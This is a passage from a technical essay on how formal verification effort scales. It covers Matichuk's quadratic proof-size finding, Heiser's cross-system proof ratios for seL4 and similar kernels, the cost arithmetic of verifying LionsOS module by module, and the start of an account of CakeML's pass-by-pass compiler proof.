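The curves differ even more between projects. The leading idealised coefficient ranges from 0.006 for Access to 4.1 for SATSolverVerification, a factor of almost 700. For a statement with 50 constants, the Access curve gives 27 lines of proof and the SATSolverVerification curve about 6,700. One reason is that constants vary greatly in size. A one-line abbreviation and a long recursive function each count as one constant. If one project's definitions each contain ten times as much as another's, quadratic growth makes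 its coefficient a hundred times larger.

For the same statement of 50 constants, the JinjaThreads curve predicts −230 lines. Four of the six idealised curves go negative somewhere:

| Development | Statement sizes with a negative prediction |
|---|---|
| AInvs | 35–67 |
| InfoFlow | 88–375 |
| JinjaThreads | 21–117 |
| SATSolverVerification | 4–15 |

The fitting method minimises the sum of squared errors, measured in lines. A 10% error on a 30,000-line proof adds as much to that sum as 100-line errors on each of 900 short proofs, so the long proofs largely determine the curve. The high R² values therefore mostly reflect the fit for large lemmas.

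Because the coefficients vary so much, Klein and colleagues suggest starting with a curve from a similar project and adjusting it as the new proof develops. They also point out that all the measurements come from finished work, after the specification had stopped changing. A manager would have to make the estimate while the specification was still being revised.

### Overlapping data and the idealised measure

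The 15,018 data points aren't independent, because proof sizes are cumulative. If a lemma near the bottom of a development needs 500 lines, those lines count toward the size of every lemma that relies on it. The final theorem of AInvs includes the proofs of all the other 2,789 AInvs lemmas in the sample. Statement sizes also overlap, since thousands of statements include the same specification. An ordinary significance test would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. The lemmas come from only three independent projects: seL4, JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification.

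The overlap helps explain why the two sizes rise together, since lemmas that come late in a development tend to have both more definitions and more lemmas beneath them. It is harder to explain the quadratic curve this way. If every new definition came with one ten-line lemma that relied on all the earlier lemmas, a lemma about x definitions would have a cumulative proof of 10x lines, so growth would be linear. Quadratic growth requires later definitions to add more lines of proof than earlier ones. If each new definition instead needed a ten-line lemma for every definition so far, including itself, the total would be 10 + 20 + … + 10x lines, or about 5x². Matichuk's explanation describes this kind of interaction between definitions.

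A more serious problem with the idealised measure is that it depends on the proof. A constant counts only if the proof uses its definition, and a longer proof will usually use more definitions. Some of the improvement in R² may come from this link rather than from a better measure of how hard the statement is. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the idealised size before the proof is finished. Only the raw size is available as soon as the definitions are written, so only it could serve as the early indicator of effort that the study was meant to find.

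In defence of the idealised measure, Klein and colleagues argue that a proof engineer could approximate it in advance by leaving out definitions obviously irrelevant to the statement. This might work for the InfoFlow lemmas that mention the whole specification for no reason. It seems less likely to work for AInvs, where the over-specification became apparent only after Matichuk computed the idealised sizes, years after the team wrote the first proofs.

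The quadratic finding depends only partly on the idealised measure. Raw size, which uses no information from the proof, still gives an R² between 0.72 and 0.85 in four of the six developments.

### The rest of the archive

In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 215 entries that the archive held in April 2015. With idealised sizes, about half of the entries had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve. Another fifty had an R² between 0.5 and 0.7, and fifty had one above 0.7. The best fits were mostly in software verification, and their leading coefficients ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. The team concluded that statement size alone is too coarse to estimate proof size, but that it might be useful as part of a more sophisticated measure.

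They looked at three of the largest entries more closely:

| Entry | R², raw | R², idealised |
|---|---|---|
| JinjaThreads | 0.346 | 0.712 |
| Group-Ring-Module | 0.487 | 0.622 |
| Psi_Calculi | 0.349 | 0.431 |

Psi_Calculi formalises a family of languages for describing concurrent processes. Most of its lemmas mention the one large definition that gives the language its meaning, so they have a raw size of about 100 whether their proofs are long or short, and no curve relating raw size to proof length could fit them. The same could happen in any verification where most lemmas mention one very large definition.

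A quadratic curve fits Group-Ring-Module moderately well, even though it is a development in abstract algebra and has no code to check properties against. Blanchette and colleagues attribute the fit to the hierarchical way its proofs build on one another. A quadratic fit is therefore weak evidence for the n × k explanation, since other structures can produce one too.

Klein and colleagues read the archive results as further evidence that the relationship holds for software verification, though not for formal proofs in general. That is reasonable, but 146 of the archive's 215 entries were filed under computer science, so one would expect most of the good fits to come from there anyway. The share of software verifications that fit well would be more informative, but Blanchette and colleagues don't give it.

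Their study isn't fully independent either, since Matichuk co-wrote it and all the proofs are in Isabelle. No replication in Rocq, HOL4 or Lean has turned up. These systems differ a lot in proof language and automation, so lines of proof might grow differently in each. Research on proof effort is sparse, and the survey of proof engineering by Ringer and colleagues covers productivity and cost estimation in less than a page.

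### From lemmas to whole systems

The study measured lemmas, but the abstract of Matichuk's thesis goes further. It describes the analysis as demonstrating that the effort of a proof grows quadratically with the size of the specification. Getting from lemmas to effort, and from there back to code, takes a chain of four links:

| Link | Relationship | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code → lines of specification | linear | Yes, for the functions that seL4 offers to programs |
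| Lines of specification → constants in a statement | assumed linear | No |
| Constants in a statement → lines of proof | quadratic | Yes, for lemmas in six developments |
| Lines of proof → person-weeks | linear | Yes, for nine projects around seL4 |

Matichuk acknowledges that the second link was "not measured" but argues that it should be linear. Checking this would not be hard, because the kernel functions for which Staples and colleagues counted lines of specification also appear as constants in Isabelle. Someone could count the constants beneath each function and compare that number with the function's line count.

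The measured relationships are also hard to combine because each uses a different unit (a kernel function, a lemma or a project). Klein and colleagues wanted to measure effort per kernel function too, but the team's records don't show which proofs an engineer was working on at a given time. They add that there is little evidence for the two linear relationships beyond seL4.

Even if every step in the inference were established, it would still rest on the assumption that a larger system lies further along the same curve. Matichuk's projection for programs of 100,000 lines depends on this assumption. But a system ten times larger would have its own definitions and therefore its own curve, and the coefficients show that two curves can be far apart.

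Some programs take far more effort to verify than any formula based on size would predict. Matichuk gives the example of a short program that asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If its integers can be arbitrarily large, verifying it is at least as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Matichuk argues that such programs are rare. People have to be able to convince themselves informally that their software works, so most of the work of verifying it is checking each property against the whole program rather than solving hard problems.

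Klein and colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2015 talk. On their slides, they answered "Of course not" to the question of whether anyone can predict the size of a proof, then asked whether it might be possible for program verification, "At least statistically, some of the time?" Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the web page for this line of research, lists the quadratic result among its milestones. Its open challenges include predicting how large a proof will be, given a specification and a correct program.

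Matichuk expects the quadratic relationship to hold most consistently for invariants over code that isn't modular. Microkernels are an extreme case of such code, and four of the six developments came from them. The study doesn't compare modular and non-modular systems of similar size, so it can't show how much of the quadratic growth a modular design would avoid.

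## Comparing seL4 with other verified kernels and systems

Finding out whether larger systems need disproportionately larger proofs means comparing whole systems rather than lemmas, and few suitable ones exist. Heiser lists six in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, with sizes in thousands of lines:

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification |
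|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| XXX | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| YYY | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

CertiKOS (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) is a kernel that several processors can execute at once. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, with a small verified core that protects the virtual machines from everything else. Ironclad, presented by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues in *Ironclad Apps*, is a set of verified applications rather than a kernel. The applications process a user's data on a remote machine and ran on an existing verified microkernel. XXX and YYY are Rust systems that Heiser leaves unnamed because his post criticises a paper that compared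 all six systems by their ratios.

### Checking the figures

For seL4, the specification and proof sizes match those in the 2009 paper. The code size matches neither the 8,700 lines of C nor the 7,500 that the team verified, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. For the other named systems, *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a newer Rust microkernel, lists proof-to-code ratios of 14.9 for CertiKOS, 6.9 for SeKVM and 4.8 for Ironclad, all close to Heiser's.

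The specification sizes are harder to compare. SeKVM's core has 34 layers, whose specifications total 6,000 lines. Heiser's figure of 1,700 lines covers only the top layer, which defines everything the core does. The comparison with seL4 is fair because the table also leaves out seL4's 13,000-line executable specification. But counting all of SeKVM's layers and only seL4's abstract specification would make SeKVM's specification look longer, even though SeKVM has less than half as much code.

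YYY's proof-to-code ratio was 7.5 in the paper that Heiser criticises and 2.3 in the table above. Heiser says only that some of the figures are updated. The change in YYY's ratio is comparable to the difference between seL4's ratio and SeKVM's.

### Why the ratios mislead

The criticised paper seemed to show that verification had become three to four times as efficient since seL4. Heiser objects that the specifications are not equally complete, as in the sorting example, and that ratios can be compared only if proof size grows linearly.

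seL4 and SeKVM show how much the assumption of linear growth matters. seL4 has 34 lines of proof per line of specification, while SeKVM has 14. If growth is linear, the SeKVM team needed less than half as much proof for the same job. If growth is quadratic, seL4's specification, which is 2.9 times as long, should take 2.9 times as much proof per line, or about 41 lines. By that standard seL4 did slightly better than SeKVM.

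Heiser takes the quadratic relationship from the lemma study by Matichuk and colleagues. Most of those lemmas came from seL4, so he is judging seL4 largely by a relationship derived from its own proofs.

The way a team writes its code also affects the ratio. Gordon (2025) points out that most verification projects write "proof-oriented code" from scratch. This seems to improve the ratio but doesn't show how well a tool handles existing software. The seL4 team designed its kernel for verification, whereas SeKVM's developers adapted an existing hypervisor.

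### The exponent implied by each pair

Instead of judging by eye how well Heiser's quadratic curves fit the six systems, one can calculate the exponent directly. Suppose that proof size P depends on specification size S as P = cSᵏ, with the same c for two systems. Then

k = ln(P₁/P₂) / ln(S₁/S₂).

The exponent k is 1 for linear growth and 2 for quadratic growth. For seL4 and SeKVM, k = ln(165/24) / ln(4.9/1.7), or about 1.8. The table gives k for each pair of systems verified with the same kind of tool, calculated once from specification size and once from code size.

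| Pair | Exponent from specification size | Exponent from code size |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 and SeKVM | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| seL4 and CertiKOS | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| CertiKOS and SeKVM | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| Ironclad and YYY | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Ironclad and XXX | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| YYY and XXX | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The −7.1 arises because CertiKOS has a slightly shorter specification than SeKVM but four times as much proof. A longer specification doesn't make a proof shorter, so the assumption that both systems have the same c must be wrong. There are good reasons for c to differ. For example, CertiKOS allows several processors to run kernel code at the same time, while the seL4 proof covers a single processor.

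Even the more plausible exponents are sensitive to differences in proof style and tools, because the systems are so similar in size. seL4's specification is only 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's. If the seL4 team's style or tools made its proofs twice as long for the same task, correcting for that would lower the exponent from 1.8 to 1.2. If one specification were a hundred times as long as the other, the same correction would change the exponent by only 0.15. A factor of two is small for such differences, since the leading coefficients in the lemma study varied by a factor of seven among the four seL4 developments alone.

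Even together, the six systems give only a rough estimate of how effort grows with size. The best straight line through them on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.0. That range includes no growth, linear growth and quadratic growth.

For the three systems verified in proof assistants, the exponents based on code size all fall between 2.1 and 2.6, making them much more consistent than those based on specification size. Heiser notes that a quadratic in code size fits these three reasonably well, but dismisses the comparison because it ignores the specifications. The agreement may well be luck, because seL4 has only 1.3 times as much code as CertiKOS, and a twofold difference in c between them would change the pair's exponent by 2.6.

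### Solver-based verifiers

The solver-based systems have less proof for their size than most of the others. Heiser puts the advantage at a factor of five if one accepts the quadratic curves as predictors. The figures in the table give a smaller factor, between 2.6 and 4. Proof size divided by the square of specification size (both in thousands of lines) is 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, compared with 2.7 for Ironclad and 2.1 for YYY. Including CertiKOS, at 48, would make the advantage much larger.

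XXX is the exception, at 14. Heiser suspects that XXX is so small that the constant and linear terms still matter. As a rough check, a curve with a constant and a quadratic term that passes through XXX and Ironclad predicts about 16,600 lines of proof for YYY, which has 11,000. Adding a positive linear term makes the prediction worse. So Heiser's explanation may account for part of the discrepancy, but the three systems don't lie on one such curve.

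None of this shows how the effort of solver-based verification grows, and the lemma study covered only Isabelle. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) timed experts as they wrote proofs in F* and Verus, but the tasks took between 12 and 45 minutes on average, too short to show what happens in a large system. *Verus* (2024) reports 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code across several case studies. It also reports checking speeds 3 to 61 times those of competing tools, but this doesn't show how checking time grows.

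Earlier work with VCC, a solver-based verifier for C, provides only limited evidence that verification effort grows linearly with system size. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* reports similar annotation ratios for two systems of very different sizes. A simple hypervisor needed 7,700 tokens of annotation for 2,500 tokens of code, or about three to one, and Microsoft's Hyper-V, with about 100,000 lines, needed at most three lines of annotation per line of code. But VCC's users verified only about a fifth of Hyper-V and did not prove its global security properties, which are the ones most likely to involve the whole system.

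The best available comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured several programs in the same tool on the same machine. Their proof counts include specifications.

| Program verified in Verus | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio | Checking time, one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page table of NrOS, a research operating system | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 | 1 min 52 s |
| Page table of Atmosphere | 496 | 2,168 | 4.4 | 33 s |
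| Mimalloc, a memory allocator | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3 | 8 min 12 s |
| Atmosphere, whole kernel | 6,048 | 20,098 | 3.3 | 3 min 29 s |
| VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines | 7,915 | 16,101 | 2.0 | 61 min 24 s |

Here the ratio falls as the programs get longer, whereas quadratic growth would make it rise. But the programs are very different. Chen and colleagues describe VeriSMo as conceptually simpler than Atmosphere, and say that its developers also accepted much longer checking times to write less proof. Its low ratio therefore reflects work shifted from people to the solver.

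The two Atmosphere rows come from one team and one kernel. The whole kernel has 12.2 times as much code as its page table, but only 9.3 times as much proof, and it takes 6.3 times as long to check. If proof size and checking time grow as powers of code size, the exponents are about 0.9 and 0.7. However, page tables involve intricate reasoning about pointers, and that, rather than size, may be why this one needed more proof per line than the rest of the kernel.

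### Heiser's interest and forecast

Heiser helped lead the work on seL4, and his post defends it. He concludes that seL4 "actually does pretty well" among systems verified in proof assistants. His arithmetic on the ratios is still sound, and he warns against reading too much into so few data points. His conclusion about seL4 is weaker because it depends on the quadratic relationship holding between systems.

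Heiser also predicts in the post that nobody is likely to verify a system truly like seL4 at a much lower cost soon, and that solver-based tools have practically no chance of handling anything as complex. Every supposedly similar but simpler system that Heiser has seen sacrifices generality or performance.

Six months later, Chen and colleagues published probably the nearest thing to a counterexample. Atmosphere is a microkernel with capabilities, and its verified parts took about 1.5 person-years, compared with 11 for the seL4 proof. Sending a message and receiving a reply is nearly as fast as on seL4, taking 1,058 processor cycles compared with 1,026. Atmosphere does make other compromises. Some long operations, such as terminating a group of processes, can block the rest of the system, whereas seL4 breaks such operations into steps. Atmosphere's top-level specification has 2,900 lines,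 compared with 4,900 for seL4. These results make Heiser's second prediction look too confident, though they don't settle whether a solver could verify seL4 itself.

### When ratios are useful

Comparing the page tables of NrOS and Atmosphere is especially informative because they do similar jobs, have similar verification goals and are verified with the same tool. Atmosphere's proof-to-code ratio is a third of NrOS's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how the two systems store permissions. NrOS nests the permissions for each level of the table inside the level above, so its proof has to unfold them one by one. Atmosphere stores them all in one place. Proving that a new mapping leaves the others unchanged takes about 200 lines in NrOS and 30 in Atmosphere.

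Ratios also give some indication of labour, as long as people write the proofs. The table combines the line counts above with the person-years reported for each project.

| System | Proof ÷ code | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines of code | Lines of proof per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 13,000 |
| Ironclad | 4.8 | 3 | 0.43 | 11,000 |
| SeKVM | 6.4 | 2 | 0.53 | 12,000 |
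| CertiKOS | 15 | 2 | 0.31 | 48,000 |
| seL4 | 19 | 11 | 1.3 | 15,000 |

Apart from CertiKOS, the teams produced between 11,000 and 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, despite using four different tools. The estimates are rough, and the CertiKOS figure may leave out work on an earlier single-processor version, but they suggest that the link Staples and colleagues found between proof length and labour around seL4 holds more widely. If so, a manager planning a system similar in size and specification to an existing one can use the proof-to-code ratio as a reasonable guide to effort. The ratio is weak evidence of which tool or team is better.

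When AI writes the proofs, the ratio of proof to code no longer indicates how much labour they took. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports about 240 lines of proof per line of code for xv6, a small teaching kernel, after only 102 days of work.

Readers need the sizes behind a proof-to-code ratio, whatever it is used for. Chen and colleagues count 14,300 lines of specification as part of Atmosphere's proof, including 2,900 that describe the kernel's top-level behaviour. Leaving out only the top-level part lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 2.8, and leaving out all the specification lowers it to about 1. Heiser's table counts specifications separately, so Atmosphere's published ratio isn't directly comparable with the ratios there.

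Researchers still report such ratios. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel, and reports that two of the program's correctness proofs are fourteen times its size. The program has 4,757 lines in the language its developers used to verify it, and 6,616 lines when converted to C. The two proofs therefore have about 67,000 lines if the ratio is based on the first count, or 93,000 if it is based on the second.

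## LionsOS and the case for verifying modules separately

If the effort of a proof grows with the square of its specification's size, ten small proofs take much less work than one proof ten times as large. Heiser makes this argument in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, and Heiser's research group is building an operating system, LionsOS, on the same idea. In this approach, called compositional verification, engineers prove each module separately against an interface specification, which states everything the other modules may assume about it. They then derive the result for the whole system from the interface specifications alone.

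### The arithmetic of splitting a system

Suppose it costs aS² to verify a system whose specification has size S, for some constant a. If the system consists of k equal modules, each has a specification of size S/k, and the total cost is

k × a(S/k)² = aS²/k.

Verifying ten modules separately therefore takes a tenth of the effort of verifying the undivided system. With a fixed number of modules, effort still grows quadratically with system size. But if the modules stay at a fixed size m as the system grows, then k = S/m and the total effort is amS, which is linear in S, because doubling the system's size doubles the number of modules without changing the effort each one takes.

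Heiser calls this argument "vastly over-simplified". Real modules differ in size, and the largest one dominates the total effort. A module with half of the specification takes a quarter as much effort as the undivided system, however finely the rest is split. The modules' specifications will also almost certainly add up to more than the original one. If they are g times as long in total, the effort is g²aS²/k, so splitting saves work only when k is greater than g², which means more than four modules if the total length doubles.

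Somebody also has to write the interface specifications and prove that the modules work together. Suppose this adds a fixed cost c per module. The total is then

aS²/k + ck,

which is lowest when k = S√(a/c). The table uses made-up values: a specification of 20,000 lines, with S in thousands of lines, a = 1 person-week and c = 4 person-weeks.

| Modules | Verifying the modules | Interfaces | Total person-weeks |
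|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 404 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 160 | 170 |

The best choice is ten modules of 2,000 lines each. For a specification twice as long, the best choice is twenty modules of the same size, which take 160 person-weeks. So effort still grows linearly with the specification's length, but splitting the system too finely adds unnecessary work.

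Interactions between modules are a bigger problem. If every module can interact with every other, k modules form k(k − 1)/2 interacting pairs. The next table keeps the modules at 2,000 lines, so each takes 8 person-weeks to verify, including its interface, and adds one working day (0.2 person-weeks) for each interacting pair.

| Lines of specification | Modules | Person-weeks if all pairs interact | Person-weeks if each module has four neighbours |
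|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 89 | 84 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 1,790 | 840 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 107,900 | 8,400 |

When all pairs of modules interact, the last tenfold increase in size multiplies the effort by 60, and growth approaches quadratic again. Larger modules would help, since they leave fewer pairs to check. With about 260 modules instead of 1,000, the largest system would take about 23,000 person-weeks. If the team always chose the best number of modules, the effort would eventually grow as S to the power 4/3. But the verification tool may not be able to handle modules that large.

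For separate verification to give linear growth, a system has to meet four conditions:

1. Interfaces are small compared with the modules and rarely change, because a change can invalidate the proof of every module that uses the interface.
2. No invariant spans several modules, unless it splits into parts that each module can preserve on its own.
3. Modules cannot bypass their interfaces, and there is a proof of this. Otherwise a stray pointer in one module could corrupt another, whatever their interface specifications promise.
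4. There is a proof that the interface specifications together imply the property wanted of the whole system.

### How LionsOS is divided

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) cites the quadratic relationship as a reason to build LionsOS from simple modules with narrow interfaces. The system runs on seL4 and is intended for embedded devices, such as those in cars, aircraft and medical equipment.

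LionsOS is divided into small modules. In its network code, for example, the driver only translates between a particular network card and an interface that all Ethernet drivers share. Two modules called virtualisers, one for outgoing packets and one for incoming packets, let several programs share the card. Another module copies incoming data into memory that belongs to a single program. The modules pass buffers through queues, and each queue has one module that adds entries and one that removes them.

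Every module runs as a single-threaded process in its own address space. A developer lists the processes in a description file, along with the memory each may access and the signals it may send. The Microkit, a thin layer on top of seL4, turns this file into the kernel calls that set up the system, and seL4 then blocks any other access. For example, the Ethernet driver handles pointers to packets but cannot access the memory that contains them.

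*Trustworthy Systems R&D Update* (Heiser, 2025), a conference presentation, gives the sizes of the components that run the seL4 website. The 13 trusted modules and libraries total 3,545 lines of C, or about 270 each. The system also contains over 60,000 lines of untrusted library code and a Python interpreter of about 400,000 lines, which seL4 isolates from the trusted modules.

The network modules have between 73 and 397 lines, but a component called the monitor has 1,188. If effort grew with the square of code length, this uneven division would reduce it by a factor of about 6, not 13, and the monitor would account for over 70% of the remaining effort. Splitting the monitor would therefore save more than splitting all the other modules.

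LionsOS modules are simple partly because the system does less than a general-purpose one. Developers fix the set of components when they configure the system, which removes most of the need to manage resources globally. If a use case needs a different policy, such as another way of sharing network bandwidth, they replace the module instead of making it more general. Heiser and colleagues do not yet aim to support servers or smartphones.

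Dividing a system into small modules also makes the processor switch between them very often, which slowed down many earlier systems of this kind. But small modules don't have to be slow, at least for networking. On one Arm board, LionsOS handled a full gigabit per second of network traffic using about two-thirds of a single core, while Linux needed the whole core to handle half that rate.

### The first verified modules

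The 2025 design paper leaves verification for later. The project page, Trustworthy Systems' *LionsOS*, describes the goal as "push-button verification", with components simple enough for solvers to prove them correct. The most detailed measurements so far come from *SMT-based Deductive Verification of Device Drivers using the Pancake-to-Viper Transpiler* (Tyler, Legnani and colleagues, 2026), which verifies an Ethernet driver and the queue library it uses.

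Both are written in Pancake, a C-like language with a verified compiler. A translator converts the annotated code into the input language of Viper, a solver-based verifier. The team also wrote two interface models, one of 549 lines for the network card and one of 443 lines for the rest of the operating system.

These models specify what may happen whenever the driver reads or writes shared memory. For example, when the driver returns a used buffer by adding it to a queue, the proof must show that the queue isn't full and that the driver moves the end of the queue forward by exactly one place. When the driver checks how many buffers the other side has removed, the proof may assume only that this number has not gone down and does not exceed the number added. The proof therefore covers every possible timing of the other module without relying on its code.

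Tyler and colleagues report the effort for each property:

| Property | Person-weeks | Lines of annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The driver follows the network card's protocol | 2 | 228 |
| It keeps the queues intact | 1.5 | 123 |
| It passes on every buffer it takes | 4 | 350 |
| It doesn't leave buffers waiting while the card is idle | 2.5 | 114 |
| All of this holds when processors reorder memory accesses | 1.5 | 280 |
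| Duplicated and general annotations | – | 406 |
| Total | 11.5 | 1,501 |

The work uncovered three subtle bugs, one in how the driver used a queue and two in the ordering of memory accesses. The verified driver used 10–20% more processor time than the C version, but the team expects to reduce this overhead by improving the compiler.

The proof needed 3.5 lines of annotation for each of the 426 lines of verified code, or 5.9 if the interface models are included. It took about 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, which is less than half the figure for seL4 (1.3) but more than twice that for Atmosphere (0.25), a whole kernel. An undergraduate with no experience of automated program verification wrote the annotations, so a specialist might have been faster. But the breakdown of effort has no entry for building the translation program or writing the first version of the interface models.

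The argument for modularity requires only that the hundredth module take no more effort to verify than the first. It doesn't require small modules to take unusually little effort per line, and these results don't show that they do. So far there is only one set of measurements, but later modules could well take less effort. All Ethernet drivers share the same interface to the operating system, so Tyler and colleagues expect to reuse much of their model of it.

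Verification with Viper is not yet "push-button". Four of the functions took between one and three hours each to check, and the team had to split functions up to make the solver's task easier. If 426 lines are already difficult for the tool, making modules larger to reduce the number of interactions isn't realistic with this method.

Other parts of LionsOS have weaker guarantees or none. Heiser and colleagues used SPIN, a tool that explores every state of a model, to prove that the modules' signalling cannot deadlock, but the proof covers models of the components, not their code. In August 2026, Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* announced that another such tool had confirmed that the queue library for serial ports is correct. Shen's *Evaluating programming languages for verified LionsOS components* describes porting over 20 components, more than 5,500 lines in total, to Pancake. Porting is a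 step towards verification, but the driver and queue library together make up only about 8% of that code.

If the rest of the website's trusted code took as much work per line as the driver and queue library, verifying all 3,545 lines module by module would take two to three person-years, depending on whether the rate is based on the C or the Pancake version. This estimate excludes the work of joining the proofs together.

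### Joining the proofs

The driver's proof assumes that the other modules keep to the interface. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, 2025) sets out a method for removing this assumption. For each module, engineers write a guarantee, which limits how the module may change shared memory, and a rely condition, which limits the changes it must tolerate from others. The proofs can be combined if every module's guarantee satisfies the rely conditions of all the others.

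Taken literally, this is the pairwise case from the second table. With 13 modules there are 13 × 12 = 156 combinations to check. Most should be trivial in LionsOS, because modules that share no memory cannot interfere with each other through it. A network module shares queues with only a few neighbours, and if that remains true as the system grows, the number of nontrivial checks grows linearly with the number of modules.

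The queues also show how an invariant that spans modules can be split into local parts. Every buffer must have exactly one owner at any time, whether the network card, the driver or another module. Each module can help maintain this invariant by using only the buffers it owns and giving up ownership of a buffer when it passes it on. Invariants about seL4's capabilities are harder to split, because deleting one object can affect references throughout the kernel.

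Zhao presented the method but no completed proof for a LionsOS subsystem. According to Trustworthy Systems, Zhao gave a talk in June 2026 on a logic for verifying systems built with the Microkit, so the work was continuing.

The proof of isolation isn't complete for LionsOS either. According to the seL4 Summit programme (2026), seL4's security proofs now cover 64-bit Arm processors, but a proof that the kernel prevents leaks through timing is still in progress. There is also no formal link between the kernel's proofs and those of programs running on it, a gap that Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* calls "long-unbridged". Until someone closes it, engineers have to assume that seL4 behaves as their proofs about the modules require. A project funded by the German agency Cyberagentur aims to produce a LionsOS-based reference system with end-to-end proofs. The project is due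 to end in September 2027, according to Cyberagentur's *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten*.

### When the whole costs more than its parts

The team that verified parts of PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft, also divided its proofs. It used VCC, a tool that checks each C function separately and relies on contracts for the functions it calls. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* reports that effort still did not scale linearly with the number of modules, because the modules interacted through shared data structures.

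The functions in PikeOS are deliberately simple, but many of them work on the same data, so engineers could not settle the contract for one function without considering several others. A stronger guarantee makes a function's callers easier to verify but the function itself harder. The team had to revise the contracts repeatedly until they all fitted together, and it concluded that specification, rather than proof, had become the bottleneck. Even in 2011, after several improvements to VCC's specification language, the memory manager needed five lines of specification for every line of code.

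PikeOS is a poor match for the conditions above because its functions share memory and the team had to verify existing code without changing it. The LionsOS developers chose their module boundaries with verification in mind, and seL4 enforces those boundaries. So PikeOS mainly shows that splitting a proof helps little if the program's data remains shared. The PikeOS team, however, thought that the same problems would affect every large software system to some extent.

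The conclusion about specification seems to hold for LionsOS too, where the driver's two interface models are more than twice as long as the verified code. Tyler and colleagues wrote the model of the network card from its manual, and warn that such manuals are often wrong. A separate project is deriving device specifications from the hardware designs instead.

Interfaces may also be less stable than this argument requires. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project, who wrote that dividing proof work ideally calls for small interfaces that stay fixed, but that in practice "interfaces are rarely small or stable". They were describing the boundaries between parts of a proof, not between isolated programs. The seL4 team still divided each major proof step among its members, which let them work in parallel but didn't necessarily reduce the total effort. In LionsOS, Tyler and colleagues kept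 refining their interface models while they proved the driver's properties. This is a minor inconvenience with one verified driver, but if many modules depended on the same interface, each change could require repairing many proofs.

Heiser doesn't think modularity would make seL4 much easier to verify, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. LionsOS therefore leaves this entangled code in the kernel, which is already verified, and is meant to keep everything above it separable. This works only for services that need little shared state. LionsOS has many such services because its design is static, but a general-purpose system that creates programs and reassigns memory while running would have fewer.

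## CakeML: a compiler verified pass by pass

CakeML is a functional programming language, close to Standard ML, with a verified compiler. It is a much more complete example of compositional verification than LionsOS, where engineers have only begun to join the module proofs together. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) presented the first version of the compiler in *CakeML*, with a HOL4 proof that covers everything from parsing the source text to running the machine code.

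A compiler's correctness proof is easy to divide because compilers work in passes. Each pass removes or simplifies some feature of the program and outputs the result in an intermediate language, which the next pass takes as input. If every language has a semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do, then all passes have the same short specification, that the output program must behave like the input program. The proof for a pass depends only on the pass itself and the languages on either side of it. The semantics of those languages serve the same purpose as interface specifications in LionsOS.

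Matichuk attributed quadratic growth to larger kernels having more properties to check against more code, but a compiler has one main property to prove, however large it gets. Each pass has roughly one clause for each construct of its input language, and its proof has roughly one case for each clause, so adding passes increases code and proof in about the same proportion.

### One pass: compiling closures

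The following program defines a function that returns another function:

```
fun adder n = (fn x => x + n)
val add5 = adder 5
```

`add5` takes a number `x` and adds 5 to it, so it has to remember that `n` is 5. In ClosLang, one of CakeML's intermediate languages, `add5` is a closure, a value that combines the function's body with the values of the variables it uses. Machine code has no closures. The closure-conversion pass translates ClosLang into a simpler language, BVL, by moving each function body into a table of code and storing the rest as ordinary data. (The example leaves out an earlier optimisation that merges nested functions.)

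| | `add5` in ClosLang | `add5` in BVL |
|---|---|---|
| Body | the expression `x + n` | a pointer to the compiled code for `x + n` |
| Arguments expected | 1 | the number 1 |
| Remembered values | `n` is 5 | the number 5 |

Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe the general form of the proof for a pass. For closure conversion, it goes roughly like this:

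1. Define when a BVL value represents a ClosLang value. A block of data represents a closure if its pointer leads to the compiled body and its stored values represent the remembered ones.
2. State the theorem. If a ClosLang expression produces a result without an error, then the compiled expression, starting from a matching state, produces a matching result and ends in a matching state.
3. Prove this by induction on the execution of the ClosLang program, with one case for each construct.

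For the call `add5 3`, the compiled code checks that the closure expects one argument and jumps to the pointer. By step 1, the pointer points to the code for `x + n`, and the stored 5 is the value of `n`. The induction hypothesis covers the execution of the body, so both versions return 8.

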